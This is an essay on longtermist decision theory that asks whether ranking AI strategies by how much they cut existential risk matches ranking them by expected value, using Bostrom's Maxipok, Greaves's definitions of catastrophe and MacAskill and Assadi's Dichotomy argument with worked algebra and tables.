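# Is Reducing Existential Risk from AI a Good Proxy for Expected Value?

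## What the two measures are and how one came to stand for the other

Existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe, an event that ends Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently destroys nearly all the value its future could have had. Expected value is the probability-weighted average of how good the future might be. An AI strategy is a plan for influencing how companies and governments build, use and govern advanced AI. People who draw up these strategies often rank them by how much each lowers existential risk, then treat the result as if it were a ranking by expected value.

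Ranking options by existential risk and by expected value can give different results. Suppose a government must choose between two plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Under the first plan, a single permanent authority controls all advanced AI and can shut down a dangerous system immediately, but whoever runs it also permanently decides how everyone else may live. Under the second, several countries and companies share control and leave the largest decisions open. This makes a catastrophe slightly more likely, but it makes the future, if humanity survives, better by enough to outweigh the added risk. An official who ranks the plans by existential risk picks the permanent authority, and one who ranks them by expected value picks shared control. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) describes a case with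 the same structure about bioterrorism, in which a world government would remove a small risk of extinction but make all later civilisation somewhat worse.

### The basic terms

To work out the expected value of an action, one lists the ways the future might go if somebody takes it, puts a value on each, multiplies each value by its probability and adds up the products:

E[V] = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

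Value here means impartial value over the whole future, regardless of who enjoys it or when. Philosophers disagree about what belongs in that total. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Nick Bostrom (2013) deliberately uses a simple version, in which lives usually have positive value, the values of different lives add up, and a life's value doesn't depend on when it is lived.

Survival here means only that no existential catastrophe happens this century. In an AI takeover, AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control over humanity's future. Takeover and human extinction are different events, and neither is the same thing as an existential catastrophe, though writers on the subject commonly group takeover and extinction together. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, describes the prevailing approach to improving the future as avoiding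 futures of roughly zero value, and gives human extinction and misaligned AI takeover as the examples.

### Catastrophe without extinction, and the reverse

An existential catastrophe need not end the human species, though the word "existential" suggests that it would. MacAskill and Assadi give three examples in which people may survive. A global totalitarian regime might never fall. Evolutionary processes might wear away everything of value. Or a misaligned superintelligence might take over, produce a future of almost no value, and keep some humans alive much as humans keep giant pandas. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds less exotic cases, such as a nuclear war or pandemic whose few survivors never again get beyond subsistence.

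Human extinction can also happen without an existential catastrophe. *Homo sapiens* might evolve into another species or be replaced by beings it created. Greaves argues that this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the successors have the intelligence and sentience (the capacity for felt experience) that made humans matter. She allows that the same could be true even if AI that feels nothing took over, as long as it went on to create large numbers of beings whose lives go well. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related point that an asteroid would leave a dead or barely habitable world, whereas AI systems that had destroyed humanity would presumably carry on, build a civilisation and perhaps spread through space. The essay calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". The definitions don't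 settle the large question of whether such a civilisation would be worth anything.

Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes into four classes, using "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life in general. In human extinction, humanity dies out before technological maturity, his term for capabilities close to the feasible maximum. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", where "dismally" means that only a small part of the attainable value can ever be realised. His example is a world in which machines without consciousness replace biological minds, leaving enormous wealth but nobody to enjoy it. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently.

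An observer could recognise extinction and stagnation without any moral theory, but recognising flawed realisation and ruination requires judging how much value is missing. Existential risk is therefore partly a matter of value and can't be measured entirely separately from it. Still, Bostrom doesn't define a catastrophe as bad, or reducing the risk of one as right. He notes that one catastrophe might prevent a worse one.

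### What a proxy has to get right

A proxy is a quantity people track because the one they care about is too hard to measure. Nobody can add up the value of every possible future. Existential risk is an attractive proxy because, although it is also hard to estimate, a planner can at least name ways things could go wrong and ask which of them a strategy makes less likely.

A proxy used only to rank strategies has to meet a much weaker condition than one used to measure their value. For ranking, a strategy that cuts existential risk by three percentage points has to be worth more than one that cuts it by one point, but not necessarily three times as much. Formally, for any two available strategies x and y, x should lower existential risk by more than y exactly when E[V | x] is greater than E[V | y].

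A correct ranking is enough for choosing among options that take about the same money and time. Deciding how much money to spend, or how many years of delay to accept, for the sake of a safer option also requires knowing how much better that option is, which a ranking doesn't show.

### From astronomical waste to Maxipok

Concern about the end of humanity is older than the phrase "existential risk". MacAskill and Assadi trace it to late twentieth-century fears of nuclear winter. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit made an important argument, which Bostrom quotes at length. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. He argued that the step from 99 to 100 per cent is far worse, because it also removes all the history that might have followed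 on a planet habitable for another billion years.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, applied this kind of reasoning to technology. An advanced civilisation could support a vast population of happy people across the accessible universe, so each year of delay forgoes a great deal of value. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that a utilitarian, who wants the largest total of wellbeing, should prioritise safety over speed, where safety means the probability that space is colonised at all. His reason was that a delay loses only a small part of a very long future, while a catastrophe loses all of it. Because galaxies last for billions of years, and one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, he claimed that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

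*Past and future trajectory changes*, another Effective Altruism Forum essay, quotes the step where the substitution happens, in which the utilitarian imperative "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" becomes the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" This is a strong argument for putting safety ahead of speed. But it compares only those two options, and a planner has at least one other, which is to make the future better than it would otherwise have been if humanity survives. The argument does not show that safety beats this option too. The meaning of "astronomical waste", the phrase in Bostrom's title, later made a similar shift from speed to safety. According to the Forum's topic page *Astronomical waste*, writers who use the phrase now typically mean the loss from an expansion into space that fails or goes wrong, rather than from one that happens late.

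Ten years later, Bostrom widened the comparison to include ordinary good works. If Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, the future would contain at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Reducing existential risk by even one millionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10⁻⁸, would then be worth at least 10⁸ lives in expectation, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. Counting space settlement and minds that run on computers raises his lower bound for the future to 10⁵⁴ years of experience. He used figures like these to derive a rule he named Maxipok, "Maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'", where an outcome is OK as long as no existential catastrophe occurs.

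Bostrom wrote that this rule is "at best" a rule of thumb, since there are moral ends besides preventing catastrophe, and he recommended it as an aid to setting priorities for people whose altruism is limited. MacAskill and Assadi argue against a stronger claim, that reducing existential risk is the sole priority for anyone who weighs all times equally. This does not seem to be a straw man. *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their paper by Forethought, the research organisation that published it, says it is popular among longtermists (people who give great weight to effects on the far future) to equate improving the long-term future with reducing existential risk.

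Even if the future may hold a great many people, making sure they exist may not be the best way to help them. A smaller improvement to how well they can expect to live might sometimes do more. In 2013, Bostrom answered a version of this objection from the philosopher Nick Beckstead. He replied that many such improvements already fall under existential risk, because becoming permanently stuck in a radically worse state is itself an existential catastrophe. But in a passage that MacAskill and Assadi quote, he grants that the concept is more helpful the more sharply the likely futures divide into very good ones and very bad ones. Where plausible futures vary by degrees, a planner has to do a more complicated calculation. So the main condition for trusting the proxy comes from Bostrom, who proposed Maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi use the name Dichotomy for the view that likely futures fall into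 these two clusters, and they reject it.

They also restate Maxipok precisely enough to test. In the decisions with the highest stakes for the long term, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best on the part of its value that comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. As an illustration, they suggest thresholds of 90 per cent of the maximum for overall value and 88 per cent for the risk component. Some slack is sensible because the exact order of lower-ranked options doesn't matter. If the condition holds, the best actions all score highly on reducing risk, but some actions that score highly on reducing risk may still be bad overall. A planner who takes the largest available cut in risk therefore also needs the converse, that actions which do well on risk are near-best overall. Without it, she could end up with the permanent authority.

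### How the definition of catastrophe changes the ranking

So far, the definition of a catastrophe has been somewhat loose. Greaves surveys the possible definitions, and the choice among them matters for the proxy because two planners who define the word differently can agree on every fact about two strategies and still rank them in opposite orders.

Whether and when an event counts as a catastrophe can depend on whether one judges it by the loss it actually brings about (*ex post*) or by the loss one should expect from it beforehand (*ex ante*). Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, with a chance of around 1 per cent that somebody overthrows it. The dictators' seizure of power is an *ex post* catastrophe only if nobody ever overthrows them, but it is an *ex ante* catastrophe on the day it happens, because it removes nearly all the expected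 value of the future.

Suppose a strategy cannot prevent the seizure of power but raises the chance of escape from 1 to 10 per cent. It lowers existential risk on the *ex post* definition. It may not lower the risk on the *ex ante* definition, because a regime with a 10 per cent chance of falling still destroys most of the expected value and so still counts as a catastrophe. A planner who uses the *ex ante* definition would then give the strategy no credit, although it does the same good under either definition.

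A further choice concerns what the catastrophe destroys. Bostrom's definition refers to the loss of humanity's potential, as does that of the philosopher Toby Ord. Greaves asks what potential could be. If it is the value of the best future that remains possible, the dictatorship with a narrow way out destroys none of it, which seems plainly wrong. If it is the value to expect provided humanity acts as well as it can, the definition again leaves out permanent dictatorships, which are disasters precisely because people are not going to act that well. On the reading she thinks works, loss of potential is just loss of expected value, and she prefers to use those words. On her own definition, an existential catastrophe permanently removes a large fraction of the value that humanity's future could be expected to hold. Leaving permanence aside, an event C qualifies when

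E[V] − E[V if C] > α × (E[V] − E[V if X])

where X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity and α is a large fraction. The "if" is causal. Suppose a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent and the public then finds out. The discovery is terrible news, but it does no further damage to humanity's prospects, and Greaves sets up the probabilities so that only the original takeover counts.

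She says that either 90 or 50 per cent would be a reasonable value for α, a range wide enough to reverse a ranking of strategies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strategy A lowers the probability of extinction by 1 percentage point and strategy B lowers the probability of a bad lock-in by 2 points. A lock-in is an event that makes certain values or institutions effectively permanent, and this one would destroy 60 per cent as much value as extinction. With α at 90 per cent, the lock-in doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, so A ranks first. With α at 50 per cent, it counts as much as extinction, so B ranks first. B is in fact better, since it scores 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and A scores 1. The higher threshold gets the ranking wrong because it leaves out a large loss. If B lowered the probability of the lock-in by only 1.5 points, it would score 0.9 and A would be better, but the lower threshold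 would still put B first because it counts losses of quite different sizes as equal.

Defining catastrophe as a loss from what one currently expects also creates an asymmetry. If a wonderful future is already very unlikely, failing to reach it loses little compared with that expectation, so it is not a catastrophe, even though reaching it would be an immense gain. Greaves discusses such gains using Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt's term "existential eucatastrophe", and one of her possible examples is "friendly" advanced AI. A strategy that doubled a small chance of such a future could add a great deal of expected value without changing existential risk.

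Defining catastrophe by expected value brings the proxy closer to what it stands for but makes it much less convenient. To tell whether an event is a catastrophe, a planner now has to estimate how much value the future would hold with and without it, and she adopted the proxy to avoid such estimates. Extinction is far easier to recognise, but a planner who tracks only extinction will overlook the permanent dictatorship and the humans kept like pandas, and she may count a change of species as a disaster even when nothing of value is lost.

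## Splitting an action's value into two parts

Of the permanent authority and shared control, one gives humanity a better chance of survival, and the other gives it a better future if it survives. Simple algebra separates these two factors. It also gives an exact condition under which ranking actions by survival matches ranking them by expected value, and the share of the future's value a planner could give up for a cut in risk before the trade stops being worthwhile.

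### From a list of futures to two branches

To include survival in an expected value calculation, we can divide the possible futures into those with an existential catastrophe this century and those without one. P is the total probability of the futures without a catastrophe, so the futures with one have a total probability of 1 − P. K is the average value of the futures without a catastrophe, weighted by probability. D is the same average for the futures with a catastrophe.

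Multiplying K by P turns those shares back into ordinary probabilities and recovers what the surviving futures contributed to the original sum. Multiplying D by 1 − P does the same for the catastrophes. Adding the two gives

E[V] = P × K + (1 − P) × D

A short list with invented numbers shows that nothing goes missing in the sorting.

| Future | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
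| Wonderful | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| Mediocre | 60% | 40 | 24 |
| AI takeover | 15% | 4 | 0.6 |
| Extinction | 5% | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 44.6. Sorting the same list into branches gives P = 0.8, K = 44 ÷ 0.8 = 55 and D = 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3. The total is again 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 3 = 44.6. The formula holds under every definition of catastrophe that Greaves considers. Changing the definition moves some futures from one branch to the other, which changes P, K and D but not the total.

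### Setting the value of catastrophe to zero

Most writing on the subject drops the second term and uses E[V] = P × K. In the example, this gives 44, an error of just over 1 per cent. Dropping the term can be justified in two ways, which have different requirements.

One option is to define catastrophe so that D has to be close to zero. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by MacAskill and Philip Trammell, uses a scale on which the extinction of all Earth-originating life is worth 0 and a best feasible future is worth 1. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of one's own probability distribution over how valuable the future will be. A catastrophe is anything that essentially guarantees a future within 0.001 of zero on this scale. The paper calls P "Surviving" (S) and K "Flourishing" (F), so expected value is roughly S × F. It rejects a stricter definition, on which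 only a future worth exactly zero counts as a catastrophe, because an AI takeover is very unlikely to be worth exactly zero. Nearly all current work to prevent a takeover would then count as work on Flourishing.

The term that the approximation omits can matter more when S × F is small. If S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, then S × F is 0.08 and the missing term is at most 0.0002. For a pessimist who puts S at 0.1 and F at 0.01, S × F is 0.001 and the missing term could be almost as large, at 0.0009.

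The other justification is that the zero point of a scale of value is a matter of convenience. Rearranging the full formula gives

E[V] = D + P × (K − D)

If D is the same whichever strategy a planner picks, the first D adds an equal amount to every option and can't affect their ranking. She can then set the value of a catastrophe to zero, whatever its actual value, and measure all other value relative to it. The assumption that D stays the same fails if, for instance, some of the available strategies would make an AI takeover less bad.

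K also includes every risk that comes after this century, since a civilisation that survives to 2100 may still be destroyed in 2300. MacAskill and Trammell treat the probability of surviving later centuries, given survival in this one, as a separate factor. They assume that nobody can now change it and that it is the same for all the actions under comparison. If it were 50 per cent, it would halve the expected value of every strategy without changing their order. A strategy that did change this probability would change K, though many people would describe it as reducing existential risk. The proxy counts only risk in this century, so it would not include this benefit.

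### When the probability of survival ranks correctly

Px and Kx are the values of P and K if someone takes action x. With D set to zero, the expected value of x is Px × Kx.

P is a good proxy for expected value only if K varies little from one available action to another. K is large if the future is enormously valuable with humanity's survival and nearly worthless without it. But K could still vary with what people do, so an action's value isn't necessarily roughly proportional to how much it raises the chance of survival.

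For two actions the condition is exact. Action x is better than action y when Px × Kx is greater than Py × Ky. Dividing both sides by Py × Kx gives

Px ÷ Py > Ky ÷ Kx

If x offers the better chance of survival and a future at least as good, the proxy picks the right action, and nobody has to estimate K. It picks the wrong one only when the action with the higher P has a lower K and the proportional gap in K is larger than the proportional gap in P. A planner can therefore often check the proxy without putting a value on the future. She first has to ask whether the safer option plausibly makes the surviving future worse, and if it does, she has to estimate by what fraction.

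The condition contains only ratios, so it does not depend on the absolute size of the future. Multiplying every K by a thousand, or by Bostrom's 10⁵⁴, leaves both sides unchanged. The potentially astronomical size of the future is a strong reason to prefer reducing existential risk to ordinary good works whose effects end within a few generations, but it is no reason to prefer it to an action that makes that entire future slightly better.

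MacAskill and Trammell add a statistical argument that when there are many options, and P and K are not perfectly correlated across them, the option with the highest product is generally not the one with the highest P. They conclude that focusing entirely on survival is very unlikely to be the best course. That seems right, but the argument concerns only the single best option, and a planner might be content with one that is nearly as good. If the lowest K among her options is 99 per cent of the highest, picking the option with the highest P gets her at least 99 per cent of the greatest possible expected value.

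Even this guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because much of the total value would have existed anyway. Suppose that doing nothing gives P = 0.80 and K = 50, for an expected value of 40. Option A raises P to 0.81 without changing K, which gives 40.5. Option B raises K to 55 without changing P, which gives 44. A planner who follows the proxy picks A and gets 92 per cent of the total value she would have got from B, but only one eighth of the improvement over doing nothing.

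The same point applies more strongly to small actors. A single research group might raise P from 0.80 to 0.8001. That would be a remarkable achievement, but a fall in K of one part in 8,000 would cancel the gain. K must therefore vary little compared with how much the options change P, and most projects change P very little.

### Existential impact and trajectory impact

*Beyond Existential Risk* deals with this by measuring every action against a baseline, written b, in which one simply wastes the time or money one controls. What counts is the change from the baseline, Px × Kx − Pb × Kb. Subtracting and then adding back Px × Kb splits the change into two parts:

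Change in E[V] = (Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)

MacAskill and Assadi call (Px − Pb) × Kb the action's existential impact. It is the gain from making survival more likely, assuming the surviving future is as good as it would have been without the action. Px × (Kx − Kb) is the trajectory impact, the gain from making the surviving future better, weighted by the new probability of survival. In the example above, option A has an existential impact of 0.5 and a trajectory impact of 0, while option B has an existential impact of 0 and a trajectory impact of 4.

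Since Kb is the same for every action, ranking actions by existential impact is the same as ranking them by Px. Existential impact is the proxy expressed in units of value, and trajectory impact is everything the proxy leaves out (as long as D stays fixed). Either part can be negative, and trajectory impact can be negative even when an action makes no particular future worse, because the extra worlds in which humanity survives may be worse on average than those in which it would have survived anyway.

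The division between the two parts involves a convention. Expected value can be drawn as the area of a rectangle with width P and height K. Raising P adds a strip at the side, raising K adds a layer on top, and raising both also adds a corner where the two meet, with area (Px − Pb) × (Kx − Kb). The formula assigns this corner to trajectory impact, but one could just as well assign it to existential impact. If an action raises P from 0.1 to 0.3 and K from 10 to 20, expected value rises from 1 to 6. On MacAskill and Assadi's convention, the existential impact is 2 and the trajectory impact is 3. Assigning the corner to existential impact instead makes them 4 and 1. So whether most of the good came from improving the future can depend on the convention, although the total is 5 either way. When an action changes P and K only slightly, the corner is too small to matter.

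MacAskill discusses a different way to split the value of the future in a comment on *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, an Effective Altruism Forum post. In this model, the value of humanity's future is its average value over time multiplied by how long it lasts. He says that the phrase "existential risk" blurs the distinction between changing the average and changing the duration. A dictatorship that lasts a billion years would lower the average without changing the duration, so preventing it would be what he calls a "positive trajectory change". In the P × K model, preventing the same dictatorship counts as existential impact, provided the regime is bad enough to be an existential catastrophe. Writers who use the word "trajectory" may therefore mean different things by it, so comparing their claims requires knowing which model each has in mind.

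### The Strong World Government case

The two impacts conflict in MacAskill and Assadi's Strong World Government case. The world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero. But it would reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at every later time.

Let the value given survival be 1 if governments leave things as they are. Expected value is then 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. With the world government, survival is certain but the value given survival is 0.95, so expected value is 1 × 0.95 = 0.95. The existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, so the world government removes the risk entirely but lowers expected value by 0.04. Forethought describes this as "saving the world in a way that makes it worse".

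If the loss were much larger than 5 per cent, a defender of the proxy could use Bostrom's reply to Beckstead and count the world government itself as an existential catastrophe. That reply isn't available here because no sensible definition of catastrophe would include a loss of 5 per cent, even though this loss is five times as large as the gain.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that calling Maxipok "false" is a type error. He argues that Maxipok is a heuristic, so nobody should expect it to be right every time, and it should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might have adopted. This is a fair limit on what one invented case can show. MacAskill and Assadi stipulate both the 1 per cent and the 5 per cent, and the case gives no indication of how often real choices look like this. It does refute the idea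 that reducing existential risk is always an improvement as long as nothing catastrophic happens in exchange. It also shows that the side effect can be modest, because when there is only 1 per cent of risk to remove, any permanent loss of value above 1 per cent outweighs the benefit.

### How much future value a cut in risk can cost

The ranking condition gives this price for any cut in risk. Suppose an action raises the probability of survival from Pb to Px and lowers K by a fraction L. It breaks even when Px × (1 − L) × Kb equals Pb × Kb. Kb cancels, which leaves

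L = 1 − Pb ÷ Px = (Px − Pb) ÷ Px

If K falls by more than L, the action does more harm than good. Cutting the risk from AI from 20 to 15 per cent raises P from 0.80 to 0.85, so L is 0.05 ÷ 0.85, or 5.9 per cent. Cutting it from 90 to 85 per cent raises P from 0.10 to 0.15, so L is 0.05 ÷ 0.15, or one third. Both actions cut the risk by five percentage points, so a planner who looks only at the size of the cut would score them equally.

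| Existential risk before | Existential risk after | Loss of K that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 15% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 45% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 85% | 33.3% |
| 99% | 94% | 83.3% |

This is because a loss of K does damage only in worlds where humanity survives. At 90 per cent risk, there are few such worlds, and raising the chance of survival by five percentage points increases their number by half. At 20 per cent risk, most worlds survive anyway, so the same loss makes many futures worse while adding relatively few.

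People who agree about everything a strategy does can therefore disagree about whether to pursue it if they start from different estimates of the risk. Imagine a strict international regime for AI that cuts the risk by five percentage points and makes the surviving future 15 per cent worse. Count a surviving future without the regime as worth 1. For somebody who starts at 20 per cent risk, the regime lowers expected value from 0.80 to 0.72 (0.85 × 0.85), so they should oppose it. For somebody who starts at 90 per cent, it raises expected value from 0.10 to 0.13 (0.15 × 0.85), so they should support it. In this case the pessimist can use risk reduction as a guide to expected value, but the optimist can't.

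The gap widens further if a strategy removes a fixed share of the risk instead of a fixed number of points. Removing a quarter of a 20 per cent risk again leaves 15 per cent, and the break-even loss is still 5.9 per cent. Removing a quarter of a 90 per cent risk leaves 67.5 per cent, which more than triples the chance of survival, so K would have to fall by 69 per cent to cancel the gain.

The formula also gives the improvement in K needed to justify a riskier plan that promises a better future. Accepting a rise in risk from 15 to 20 per cent requires K to grow by a factor of 0.85 ÷ 0.80, an improvement of 6.25 per cent. Accepting a rise from 85 to 90 per cent requires an improvement of 50 per cent. The official choosing between a permanent authority and shared control needs to know whether the improvement she expects meets a threshold like this. An error of a few points in her estimate of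 the starting risk hardly changes the threshold when the risk is low, but changes it a lot when the risk is high.

### The ceiling on what survival work can add

P can't exceed 1, so a strategy that doesn't change K can multiply expected value by at most 1 ÷ Pb, which it does by removing the risk entirely. At 20 per cent risk, this maximum is 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, and reducing the risk from 20 to 15 per cent multiplies expected value by 1.0625. The maximum is 2 at 50 per cent risk, 10 at 90 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent.

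Even when this ceiling is low, reducing existential risk can do an immense amount of good, because a quarter of an astronomical value is still astronomical. Forethought makes the same point, that rejecting Maxipok doesn't lower the absolute value of reducing existential risk. The ceiling also doesn't measure how hard it is to approach, and a planner who can reliably halve a 20 per cent risk may have nothing better to do. The ceiling is useful as a benchmark for work on K. At 20 per cent risk, an action that made the surviving future 25 per cent better would do as much good as eliminating existential risk. At 90 per cent risk, it would have to make that future ten times as good to match that.

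## Checking whether futures are either very good or nearly worthless

Bostrom's condition for trusting the proxy requires likely futures to divide sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. If they do, K should barely vary between strategies. MacAskill and Assadi state this condition precisely as Dichotomy, the claim that no matter what anyone does, the difference that human-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe has a "very strongly bimodal" distribution. This means that most of the probability lies near zero or near some high value, with little in between.

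A forecast could have two peaks merely because few people will aim for anything in between. Dichotomy also says that no available action can move the future out of the two clusters. There are serious arguments for this claim, but it seems implausible at first, because the dictator of a permanently stable world regime could presumably make society as good as possible, as bad as possible, or anything between the two.

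### What Dichotomy has to establish

MacAskill and Assadi derive their precise version of Maxipok from Dichotomy by adding two assumptions, which they consider fairly innocuous and don't challenge. The first is that people can meaningfully change the total probability of the low cluster. The second is that moving a future within its cluster matters very little compared with moving it to the other cluster.

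"Very little" trajectory impact here means at most about 1 per cent of the largest existential impact of any available action. Let M be that largest existential impact and T the largest trajectory impact, positive or negative. The action with existential impact M has an overall impact of at least M − T. On the paper's illustrative thresholds, a near-best action achieves at least 90 per cent of the best overall impact, so at least 0.9 × (M − T). At most T of that comes from trajectory impact, which leaves at least 0.9M − 1.9T from existential impact. This lower bound reaches 88 per cent of M only if T is no more than about 0.01M.

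Suppose a planner's best option for survival cuts existential risk from 20 to 19 per cent. M is then 1 per cent of the value given survival, and T can be only about 0.01 per cent of that value. Since about four fifths of worlds survive, the guarantee holds only if no available action changes the average value of surviving futures by more than about 0.013 per cent. Even if "close to near-best" meant just half of the maximum, the limit would be about 0.26 per cent. So either surviving futures must be nearly identical in value, not just similar on a graph, or nobody can have much influence over which of them comes about.

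*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025, partly written with Fin Moorhouse) compares reaching a near-best future, meaning one at least 90 per cent as good as a best feasible future, to sailing to an uninhabited island. The expedition is more likely to succeed if the island is large, if the ship navigates well, or if the crew can send out several small boats and only some have to arrive. A large island stands for what the series calls "easy eutopia", where a wide variety of futures are near-best even if nobody aims at one. Good navigation stands for a society that works out what is valuable and pursues it. The small boats stand for compromise, in which a minority with the right values gets most of what it wants by trading with everyone else.

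### Whether surviving societies converge

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that any civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1 per cent of the possible value will go on to achieve 90 per cent. They compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough while the rest escape. Ranking by survival would still work if civilisations converged on something less than ideal. If cultural evolution pushed every surviving society towards the same mediocre arrangement, for example, K would be low, but no strategy could change it.

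Their counterexample is an immortal dictator who controls the world. No competitor can force this dictator to adapt, so convergence would have to come from the dictator discovering what is valuable. But the dictator might discover it and not care. If moral beliefs strongly motivate people by themselves, the dictator has a reason to avoid moral arguments, since hearing a good one would change the preferences the dictator now wants to satisfy. Societies without a dictator could fail in similar ways, or earlier decisions could prevent them from acting on what they have learnt.

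A more promising argument for convergence comes from economics. It assumes that people have quasilinear utility:

U = f(x) + g(y)

Here x is what a person spends on herself, y is what she spends on moral goods, f flattens out as x grows, and g rises roughly linearly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that U = 100 ln x + y. Another unit of personal spending adds 100 ÷ x to U, while another unit of moral spending always adds 1, so she spends no more than 100 units on herself. If she has 200 units, she spends half on moral goods, and if she has a million, she spends 99.99 per cent on them. If she cared a thousand times less about moral goods, she would spend up to 100,000 units on herself, but with a billion units she would still spend 99.99 per cent on moral goods. Future people may be rich enough for even a weak moral concern to determine how they use most of the resources in space.

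This shows that people will spend nearly everything on whatever they want without limit, but not that they will want something good without limit. A person might want to live for as long as physically possible, or to collect as many galaxies as possible. One person's wish to be the richest person alive is satisfied once she is the richest, but when many people share that wish, there is no limit to what they will spend competing. Limitless moral preferences may also be mistaken, as in MacAskill and Assadi's example of a civilisation that builds endless temples to its favoured god. Sharing evidence and arguments could bring together the views of people who want to do whatever turns out to be right, so they are more likely to converge than people devoted to one particular cause, who have no such reason to change their aims.

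*Beyond Maxipok*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives what seems to be a better reason to expect clustering at the top. A civilisation has to make many decisions correctly to get near the best accessible future, and it is extremely unlikely to do so by luck. A civilisation that succeeds therefore probably has some systematic process for making good decisions, and that process will probably get nearly everything right. Such futures are also likely to have similar amounts of matter and energy available. The great futures should then all be about equally good, and much better than nearly all others.

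If this is right, futures do come in clusters, but the division between them differs from the one between survival and catastrophe that people usually estimate. The essay assigns much of the probability to "fine futures", which have some value but very little compared with a great one. A dictatorship might think carefully for millions of years and still miss what matters, and so might a "paperclipper", an AI whose goal has nothing to do with human values. The essay therefore proposes raising the chance that good reflective processes end up steering the future, as a second target alongside avoiding existential catastrophe. A strategy could fully prevent extinction and AI takeover but make little progress towards that second target.

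### Whether value has a ceiling

On a total utilitarian view, a future with twice as much wellbeing is twice as good. On a bounded version of the view,

V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)

where each v is one individual's wellbeing and f always rises but never passes a ceiling. The hyperbolic tangent is a function of this kind. With it, a total wellbeing of 2 has a value of 0.964 and a total of 4 has a value of 0.999, so doubling the wellbeing improves the future by less than 4 per cent. If the ceiling is low enough, almost any decent surviving future will be close to it.

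Ordinary moral intuition gives this view some support. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy and free lives, war has ended, nature has recovered and there is little suffering of any kind. They report that no future seems good enough to justify trading a guarantee of this utopia for a 0.1 per cent chance of that future and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. A ceiling on value also avoids "fanaticism", the conclusion that one should make enormous sacrifices for a tiny probability of an even larger benefit.

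However, the intuition about the gamble is too weak to support the defence. Someone who weighs outcomes by expected value and refuses the gamble need only think that common-sense utopia is worth more than a thousandth of the best future. To value it at 90 per cent of the best future, she would also have to refuse a 90 per cent chance of the best future with a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and it is much less obvious that she should.

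The ceiling also has to fall within a narrow range. It must be low enough that most surviving futures come close to it, but high enough that the world hasn't come close already, or survival would add little. And because f applies to a total, the value of adding something depends on what the total already contains. How much good people can do today would then depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived and whether there are happy aliens in distant galaxies, which seems absurd.

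If there are many such aliens, a bounded view may not make surviving futures similar in value. Humanity's whole future would add little to a very large total, and any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch. A future with ten times as much wellbeing would therefore be nearly ten times as good, as it would be without an upper bound.

Suffering raises a further difficulty. MacAskill and Assadi imagine an "infernotopia", in which somebody has used all the solar system's resources to support huge numbers of beings in excruciating pain. A decision-maker can leave this future as it is, or use a technology that will painlessly end civilisation before it arrives with probability p and otherwise make the infernotopia ten times larger. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only when p is above 0.9. (The paper gives the condition as p below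 0.1, apparently because the two probabilities were swapped.) That threshold seems at least fairly plausible, and it implies that badness keeps growing with scale even if goodness doesn't.

Very bad futures would then vary enormously in value, and making one of them less bad could be among the most important things anyone does. Survival might also have negative expected value. There are about 10²² star systems within reach, so if a utopia in one solar system is close to the upper limit on value, the worst possible future is more than 10²² times further from zero than the best one. A probability of more than 1 in 10²² of that worst future would be enough to make the expected value negative. It is hard to justify so low a probability, even if one doubts that beings able to end their own lives would remain in such misery. A defender could also set a lower limit on value, but would then have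 to accept that an infernotopia ten times larger may be scarcely any worse.

### Whether the best uses of resources are vastly better than the rest

Dichotomy might also hold because almost every use of resources produces far less value than the best one. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources "valorium". If pleasure is the only good, valorium might be the computing material that generates the most pleasure per joule. If valorium is thousands of times better than anything else a civilisation is likely to make, a future either contains a lot of it or is nearly worthless by comparison.

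They make this claim, "extremity of the best", precise by comparing two groups of likely future uses of resources, assuming humanity avoids extinction in the near term. The first group contains all uses at least 90 per cent as efficient as the most efficient use. The second contains all uses that have positive value but are less than 90 per cent as efficient as the use at the 99.9th percentile of efficiency. The claim is that the average value of the second group is less than a thousandth of the average value of the first.

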